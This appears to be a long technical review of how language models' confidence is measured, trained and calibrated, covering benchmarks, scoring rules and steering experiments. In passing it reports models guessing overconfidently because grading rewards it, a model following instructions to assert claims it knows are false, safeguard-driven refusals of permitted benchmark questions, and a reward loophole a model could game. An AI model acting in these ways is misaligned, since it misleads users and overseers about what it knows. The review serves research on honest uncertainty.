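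They also trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions. This calibration did not carry over to a story-completion test, where the AUROC was 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored. Adding story completion, arithmetic and programming to the training improved the story-completion figures to 0.853 and 0.108.

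### What post-training does to answer probabilities

In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models that had been trained further with human feedback. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, this post-training seems to have mostly made the probabilities too extreme without otherwise distorting them. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

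OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known comparison, a pair of plots for multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. The comparison is valuable because outsiders can rarely test a leading model at both stages. But it covers only this question format, which suits base models best.

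*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with open questions. It tests five open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Confidence is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The results for Mistral 7B are stark:

| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | ECE | High-confidence errors |
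|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.3% | 0.097 | 97 |
| Post-trained | 41.6% | 0.378 | 1,366 |

The fall in accuracy explains only part of the rise in ECE. If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence rose from about 62% to 79% while accuracy fell by 11 points. Some of the rise in confidence could come from the form of the answers. A chat model that replies "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" gives high probabilities to the words that merely repeat the question, which raises the geometric mean. It would be worth checking whether the post-trained Mistral answered in full sentences before attributing the whole change to training.

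### Asking for a percentage

If post-training leaves a model's probabilities poorly calibrated, a tester can ask the model for its confidence instead. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this on five post-trained models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science exam collection SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. A language model graded the answers, so correct answers counted even when worded differently.

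The table gives the ECE for GPT-4. For the verbal rows, the model chose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". The researchers converted each phrase into a number using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it chose that phrase on separate questions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
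| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, survey value | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, fitted value | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often cuts the ECE by about half. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the cut was about two thirds when the model gave one guess and just under half when it gave four, but on SciQ with one guess it was only 8%. The best results on the two harder tests came from fitted phrases, which require labelled questions. Calibration on TruthfulQA was still poor, with an ECE of 0.2 or more.

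The baseline in the first row is the share of ten sampled answers per question that agreed with the most common one. The researchers used this share in place of an answer probability because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't give access to the token probabilities. They report that 20 samples did no better for GPT-3.5, so the small number of samples probably isn't why the baseline was weak.

Better calibration did not always make confidence more useful. On TriviaQA, after temperature scaling, confidence derived from GPT-4's sampled answers had a slightly better Brier score than the percentages the model stated (0.077 compared with 0.084). It also ranked the answers slightly better, with a larger area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (0.950 compared with 0.937). On SciQ, the stated percentages were better on both measures. Temperature scaling needs labelled questions, so a tester who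 had them for trivia would have had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a percentage, but a user without them would have gained a lot from asking.

The advantage of stated confidence also depended on the model. Claude 1's stated confidence on SciQ was worse calibrated than its sampled answers (0.265 against 0.216). For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, stated confidence halved the ECE on TriviaQA but was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

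Later tests, including Shen's on small models and the one on questions about tables, have mostly produced less favorable results for stated confidence. The 2023 result holds for the models of that year, but it doesn't establish that asking for a number is the best method for post-trained models in general.

### Rewards that sharpen the distribution

Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning damages calibration because it rewards a model for producing whatever the grader prefers, which moves probability to the preferred answer.

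Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 60% to Princeton and 40% to Berlin, and a right answer earns one point. If it samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers Princeton, its expected score is 0.60. Training that rewards right answers therefore raises accuracy but worsens calibration, because it pushes the probability of answering Princeton towards 1 while the chance that Princeton is right stays at 60%.

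This explains why a temperature above 1 can correct the probabilities. If training has pushed them only part of the way toward 1, the top answers to questions the model was less sure about still have somewhat lower probabilities, and a higher temperature widens the gap. Once every top answer has a probability of almost 1, the output no longer contains this information, though the model may still hold it internally.

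### Grading that pays for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a broader account of why base models make things up and why post-training doesn't stop them.

The first part extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). It compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this rule mislabels a share m of the mixture, then

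share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is a kind of calibration error, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the rule mislabels 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model writes are false.

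Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ isn't zero, multiplying every probability above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the training loss, and training would normally have found that improvement already. But the mislabelled share m stays large for facts without a pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. For these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

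Calibration of this kind is compatible with honest confidence, although the title "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (2023) seems to blame calibration. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates an equal probability. Any date it samples then has a confidence of 1/365 and is right about once in 365 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. The harm comes from showing the user the date without the 1/365. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", three attempts gave three different wrong dates. Measuring agreement between the answers would have revealed the problem.

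A model can escape the bound by saying "I don't know", but it seldom does, which the second part of the account attributes to how benchmarks are graded. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never scores worse than declining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. In a sample of ten popular benchmarks, nine grade this way, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on them will end up with a model that guesses.

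The proposed remedy is to print a penalty in the question's instructions. With a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a chance c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it, and one that is 70% likely expects −0.2, so the model should decline. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.) With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and with t = 0.9 it is 9.

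The arithmetic is correct, but the proof covers only a test-taker that knows the grading rule and maximizes its score. It doesn't establish how much of a real model's overconfidence comes from optimizing for benchmarks, which is harder to assess because human raters who prefer confident replies would produce the same behavior.

New grading rules also can't give a model information it lacks. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell its likely errors from its right answers. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model had to withhold about half its right answers to avoid most of its errors. A developer might reasonably let the model guess rather than lose that many right answers.

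Deciding when to decline requires less precise confidence estimates than calibration does. With a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model can do well by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%, even if it cannot distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. This is presumably why Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence target, which can vary between questions.

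### What current benchmarks report

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, is the main source of recent figures for recall of facts. It scores models' answers to questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This is the same as a penalty with t = 0.5. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, which include partial answers and refusals to guess.

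Scores have risen fast since the benchmark appeared in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and only four of 40 models scored above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Version 1.1, from October 2026, also made the benchmark harder by dropping the questions that most models could answer.

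The table combines Artificial Analysis' current figures with figures from two earlier snapshots of its leaderboard and from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The share of wrong answers follows from accuracy and net score. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, the limits follow from their hallucination rates and leaderboard positions.

| Model and effort setting | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
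|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | v1.1 | under 79% | at least 12% | at least 8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | v1.1 | at most 66% | at most 4% | at least 32% | 4% |

The table has no column for calibration error because the benchmark records only whether a model answered and whether it was right. It does show two different kinds of reliability. Fable 5.2 answers nearly everything and is usually right, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers but doesn't fully answer about a third or more of the questions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2 have nearly the same share of declined or partial answers, so Fable 5.2's higher score comes mostly from greater knowledge.

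A hallucination rate of 57% or 59% sounds alarming, and it is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. For Fable 5.2 that share is about 13%. The rate also says little about calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. Its developer can let it answer everything or have it decline the 40 doubtful ones:

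| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 81 | 19 | 0 | 62 | 100% |
| Decline below 0.9 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 54 | 7% |

The model's confidence is the same in both rows. The first policy has the worst possible hallucination rate but the better net score, because a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes any answer with confidence above 50% worth giving. A very small model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, and some very small models do rank near the top on this measure. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, once ranked first with a rate of 1%.

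Developers seem to move this threshold from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two models know roughly the same facts, then slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were right, and Mythos 5.1 was guessing a little more than a one-point penalty for wrong answers would justify.

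Figures for open-weight models are harder to find. A comment on the forum Hacker News gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. Its figure of 86% for GPT-5.5 matches the leaderboard. Its figure of 48% for Claude Fable 5 fits less well, because combined with that model's 65% accuracy it would give a net score of 48, higher than the 44 that later led the same set of questions. These numbers may mix different settings, but the gap between 94% and 28% is wide enough that it would probably remain after correcting for that.

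Models can also refuse questions for reasons other than low confidence. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, while refusing 9% of the questions. Its safeguards caused the refusals. On the science test GPQA Diamond, its accuracy was 93% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable's scores on AA-Omniscience also include such a fallback, so they describe a combination of models. A tester who treated every refusal as low confidence would badly misjudge Fable's calibration on biology or chemistry.

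The developers' own figures don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test under hallucinations, which covers cases users flagged, and the October addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra has the same heading. Flagged conversations are useful for finding errors, but they leave out the errors nobody noticed, where confidence misled the user most.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra also gave a hallucination rate, which Fortune (2026) found, by comparing archived copies, had changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described its changes to the announcement as fixes. They raised the reported improvement over Sol from threefold to nearly fivefold. Neither Astra rate is comparable with the 59% that Artificial Analysis reported for the later Astra, which is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer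 correctly, on a test designed to be hard.

### Reasoning before answering

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which GPT-3.5 did only on request. A tester can therefore ask for a model's confidence before or after it reasons, and *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the correct confidence differs between the two. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts, its confidence before it starts should be 0.6. After it has reasoned its way to a particular answer, its confidence should be high if that answer is right and low if it is wrong.

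*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that closed and open models state before and after answering, using 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated in nearly all settings, and it predicted correctness better. The improvement was modest and was largest in mathematics. This makes sense because working through a calculation can reveal a mistake, while thinking longer about a fact, such as where someone died, often adds no evidence.

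In older results, step-by-step reasoning slightly improved the calibration of stated confidence, although Tian and colleagues conclude that it did not. On SciQ, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.323 with reasoning, compared with 0.234 when it gave an answer and a confidence number together. But the version with reasoning asked for the number in a second message, and doing that without reasoning gave an ECE of 0.340. The two-message format therefore accounts for the higher ECE. When both versions used two messages, reasoning lowered the ECE by 0.01 to 0.02 on all three datasets.

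More reasoning has only a small effect on recall in current models. On AA-Omniscience, raising Fable 5.2's effort from "high" to "max" increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67. The hallucination rate implied by these figures stayed at about 57%, so the model was no more likely to decline the questions it didn't get right.

### A number that depends on the prompt

The comparison between one message and two is part of a larger problem. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence on the same SciQ questions in several ways:

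| Prompt | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.234 | 0.084 |
| One guess, probability in a second message | 0.340 | 0.203 |

With the same model and questions, the error varies by a factor of five across prompts. Listing alternatives probably helps because it leaves less probability for the first guess, much as people become less sure when they have to think of reasons they might be wrong. Temperature scaling removes most of the difference between the first three prompts, so their wording mainly shifts the whole confidence scale. A result such as "GPT-3.5 has an ECE of 0.23 on science questions" would therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

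Rewording the question adds further variation. Cox and colleagues suspected, from comparing Llama 2's base and chat versions, that post-trained models are more sensitive to rewording. A company that builds a product on a model can also add instructions the user never sees. Anthropic found that, when the harm seemed low, Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models did. An instruction to sound certain could presumably also change the confidence percentage a model states.

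### What outsiders cannot measure

Outside testers can't make several of the measurements behind the results above on closed models. For example, they don't have the base versions of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't repeat OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training. If one of these newer models is overconfident, they can't tell whether post-training caused it.

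Outsiders also cannot read the internal states of closed models, which may hold the best confidence signal for factual questions. In the open models studied in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, simple classifiers that read internal states had an ECE 0.17 to 0.18 lower than stated confidence on factual questions and an AUROC about 0.10 higher, with smaller gains in mathematics. If closed models are similar, their stated percentages leave out much of the information their internal states contain about their recall, but outsiders cannot check this.

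Missing token probabilities are a smaller loss than they used to be, at least for models that reason first. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning texts r the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose 70% of these texts lead to the answer "Princeton" and 30% to "Berlin", and each text makes its answer practically certain. The token probability of the final answer is then close to 1 either way. To estimate the 70%, a tester has to run the model repeatedly and count the answers, which works just as well without access to token probabilities.

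Estimating confidence by sampling a model repeatedly and counting how often an answer appears takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.9 appears in all ten of ten samples 35% of the time, and one with probability 0.99 does so 90% of the time. Ten samples can therefore hardly distinguish the two, although if the model is calibrated, the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 1%. This matters because users are most likely to rely on an answer without checking it when confidence is high.

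Penalties of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose could give outsiders another way to measure a model's calibration. If a model answers a question when the stated confidence target is 75% but declines it at 90%, it acts as if its confidence is between the two. Repeating this with several targets would produce a reliability diagram using only answers and refusals. The test would have to distinguish refusals caused by doubt from those caused by a safeguard, and it would show only how the model acts on its confidence under that prompt.

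## Experiments that train or alter a model's confidence

Comparing finished models shows how well their confidence matches their accuracy, but not what that confidence depends on. Researchers who have a model's weights can learn more by training the model to report its chance of being right, or by changing its internal state while it chooses between answering and declining.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

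Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, from a collection of about 120,000 medical questions, and from 120,000 generated arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each come in four-option and ten-option versions, which makes five datasets.

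Lettered options allow exact measurements. A model's accuracy on one question is the probability it gives to the right letter. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

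The researchers added small trainable parts to a copy of each model, and a readout that turns the last layer's activity into a number from 0 to 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. Because training also left the copy unable to answer questions, it is used only to supply the confidence for the original model's answers.

The tests cover whole topics that were kept out of training. The medical test covers only ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, and the MMLU-Pro test covers computer science, history and philosophy. The arithmetic test consists of multiplications by a single digit, which is much closer to the training material, since that included additions with single digits and multiplications by larger numbers.

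Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Part of the increase may come from the change of method, because the untrained models wrote out a percentage while the trained ones used the readout. The post-trained models also received plain text without their usual chat format, which may have made their stated percentages worse.

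### Accuracy or consistency

Confidence that follows consistency can look much like confidence that follows accuracy, because a good model is usually consistent when it is right. The two differ when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose the Einstein question has four options, of which Princeton is right:

| Princeton | Berlin | Zurich | Bern | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
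| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If confidence follows consistency, it will be the same in the first and last rows, and a plot of confidence against accuracy will be U-shaped.

Qwen3.5 9B produced this U on the medical questions. Its trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence never fell below 0.25, the level of a blind guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

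To summarise all ten models, the researchers subtracted the second correlation from the first, so that a positive number means confidence follows accuracy more closely. On held-out topics from the training dataset, the difference was −0.12 for medicine and MMLU-Pro and +0.27 for arithmetic. They then tested every trained model on all five datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
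| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Medicine and MMLU-Pro | −0.14 |
| Medicine or MMLU-Pro | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Whether confidence follows accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. Arithmetic questions alone don't make confidence follow accuracy, since the confidence of models trained on other subjects followed consistency on arithmetic too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the average distance in meaning to the 100 nearest training questions grew. Even after averaging over all the models, the correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

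Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on medicine and MMLU-Pro, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics, so the model seems to have memorised which questions it gets wrong.

The readout sits at the last layer, where the model computes its answer probabilities, so it may only reflect how concentrated those probabilities are. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the readout in the middle of the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro, but on arithmetic, where it had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared (from +0.27 to +0.02). So the consistency signal exists well before the output.

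They interpret the accuracy signal as a track record, meaning that the model has learned how well it does on familiar kinds of question, as an outside observer could. I doubt that this fully explains the arithmetic result, because all the test problems belong to one category, and a track record by category would give them nearly the same confidence. Predicting the probability of the right option is much easier for a copy that can work out which option is right, and 108,000 training problems may have taught the copy to multiply better than the original. The confidence would then come from the copy's better multiplication, but the experiment doesn't test this.

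### Why consistent errors escape

Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option for each of 1,000 questions and is right on 800 of them. If its confidence depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, training can at best teach it to report 0.8 for all 1,000. That is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the 200 errors from the correct answers. In another subject, the model might be right only half the time at the same concentration. It would still report 0.8, which is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

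Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from a model's internal signals, because a model can learn a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one. If so, more calibration training would not help with those errors. Their results cover small models, compressed to 4 bits, that answer without reasoning first, so larger models may have better signals. But the experiment shows that when a model is trained on its true accuracy, its confidence can still follow something else.

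A consistency signal would also help to explain why this kind of training often carries over to new subjects, because the signal exists for any question. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination in subjects outside the training data, including medicine and law. However, models trained to rate their confidence in single answers got no better at comparing their confidence across two questions, and vice versa. Training on both tasks gave broader gains.

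### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

Training of this kind works because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which a short proof shows for every probability. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The expected error is therefore lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

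Squared error alone is enough to train calibrated confidence if the answer is fixed. If the model also chooses the answer, it can get zero error by giving one that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This is because the expected error of a calibrated answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. "Einstein died on the Moon, confidence 0%" has zero error, while "Einstein died in Princeton, confidence 60%" has an expected error of 0.24 if the 60% is calibrated.

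Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

and its expected value is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward for an answer is still highest when the model states the true probability p that the answer is correct, and that highest value is now p². Answering "Princeton" with 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36, while answering "the Moon" gets 0, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with its true probability.

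Some scoring rules can favor an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, over one that is probably right. If the logarithmic score replaces squared error, a right answer given with confidence q scores 1 + ln q and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q). Answering "Princeton" with an honest 60% then has an expected score of −0.07, while answering "the Moon" with 0% scores 0. The same can happen under squared error if correctness has too little weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a version that gives correctness a weight of α and calibration the remaining 1 − α, and shows that honest confidence is best for any α below 1. But with α = 0.25, Princeton has an expected score of 0.72 and the Moon scores 0.75. Correctness needs at least half the weight to guarantee that the more probable answer has the higher expected score.

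Even the equal-weight reward has a tie that may disturb training. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model's confidence is 0. Reducing the weight of the squared error to one third gives every right answer a reward of at least 0.67.

Reward functions with the same optimal confidence can still penalize departures from it very differently. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a hybrid reward that equals q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability of a right answer is 0.80, stating 0.99 lowers the average reward by 0.04 under squared error and 0.41 under the hybrid. The hybrid's penalty is smaller at the low end, where stating 0.20 when the true probability is 0.01 lowers the average reward by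 about 0.02, compared with 0.04 under squared error.

### What calibration rewards do in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, after removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. The model reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a confidence. The other six datasets in the study include TriviaQA, SimpleQA, and science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

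| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other six | ECE, other six | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| … with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

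After training on correctness alone, the calibration error equals the error rate on HotpotQA (37%) and on the other datasets (46%), so the model must have stated a confidence of about 100% for almost every answer. Adding the calibration term removed nearly all of this overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Accuracy did not fall on unseen subjects either, but the calibration error was still 0.21, about half the base model's error and far too large to take a stated 80% at face value. AUROC was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar questions (0.69 and 0.68), so the model's ability to rank its answers transferred much better than its calibration did. This is consistent with the results from the ten models, in which a general signal transfers but knowledge of how often it accompanies a right answer does not. HotpotQA may also be poor training data for recall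 questions, since a model can learn to lower its confidence whenever a paragraph is missing.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. One variant was first trained on 500 uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy in other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the extra training made it forget things. Calibration rewards themselves still seem compatible with accuracy.

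The proof identifies where the reward is highest but does not show that training gets there. The usual method samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this method can learn only from confidence values the model writes. If every sampled reply states 95% or 100%, training cannot reinforce an answer of 30%, even if 30% would have been better.

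Squared error may not be essential either. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a squared-error term with rewards that depend on several questions at once. One of these is for coverage, the share of questions a model can answer while keeping errors within a set limit. Removing the squared-error term made little difference or helped.

### Confidence in longer answers

A paragraph contains many claims, so a single number can't describe its reliability. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead defined a model as calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

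"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into a summary that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. In the second step, its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigned to the right answer after reading its paragraph. This discourages paragraphs that are accurate but don't help answer the question, because they leave the reader with a low probability for the right answer.

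The resulting model was better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The same was true on scientific questions and biographies. However, the first step bases confidence on how much the sampled paragraphs agree, so a false claim that appears in all of them is presented as certain in the summary.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

A well-calibrated confidence score might have no effect on what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested for an effect by giving GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model a four-option version of SimpleQA.

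Researchers first measured GPT-4o's confidence without giving it the option to abstain. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and its probabilities were so extreme that calibrating them required a temperature of 4.1, which left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, which GPT-4o chose 57% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the question's topic or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

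Confidence and abstention are linked, but only loosely. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only five points higher than before. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for its recalibrated confidence. Selecting the same number of questions by highest confidence would normally give an accuracy above 90% with such an AUROC, so either abstention depended heavily on other factors or the AUROC measures something different.

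The researchers used Gemma to get causal evidence because they could change its internal activity. They averaged this activity over 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all answered correctly, and took the difference. Adding the difference in the middle layers should make the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28% of the time without any change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

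The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting probability between the real answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. I find this split less convincing than the size of the effect. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, so the difference they added partly encodes abstention and would change the abstention rate even if the model had no separate sense of confidence. Accuracy among answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the questions Gemma had declined were only slightly harder for it than the ones it had answered.

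In the last test, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but far more often than the instruction called for. When its recalibrated confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Estimating GPT-4o's confidence from its abstentions at several thresholds would therefore have given much lower values than its probabilities did. Gemma hardly reacted to the same prompt at thresholds up to 80%, so the researchers had to choose a more effective wording from 20 paraphrases.

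### The dispute over self-monitoring

In the abstention study, each model also rated its confidence in its earlier answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the recalibrated probabilities at separating right from wrong answers. But in all four models, the ratings and probabilities together predicted abstention better than the probabilities alone. The researchers see this as a sign of a second-order signal, a judgment about the answer in addition to the strength of the evidence for it.

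In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as self-monitoring only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and comes from a representation of those states rather than from ordinary processing. They argue that earlier evidence does not meet one or both of these conditions.

Some of that evidence came from models that learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. One set of labels described whether a model's stored knowledge or contradicting text in the prompt had more influence. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, perhaps because the labels partly depend on how common the words are.

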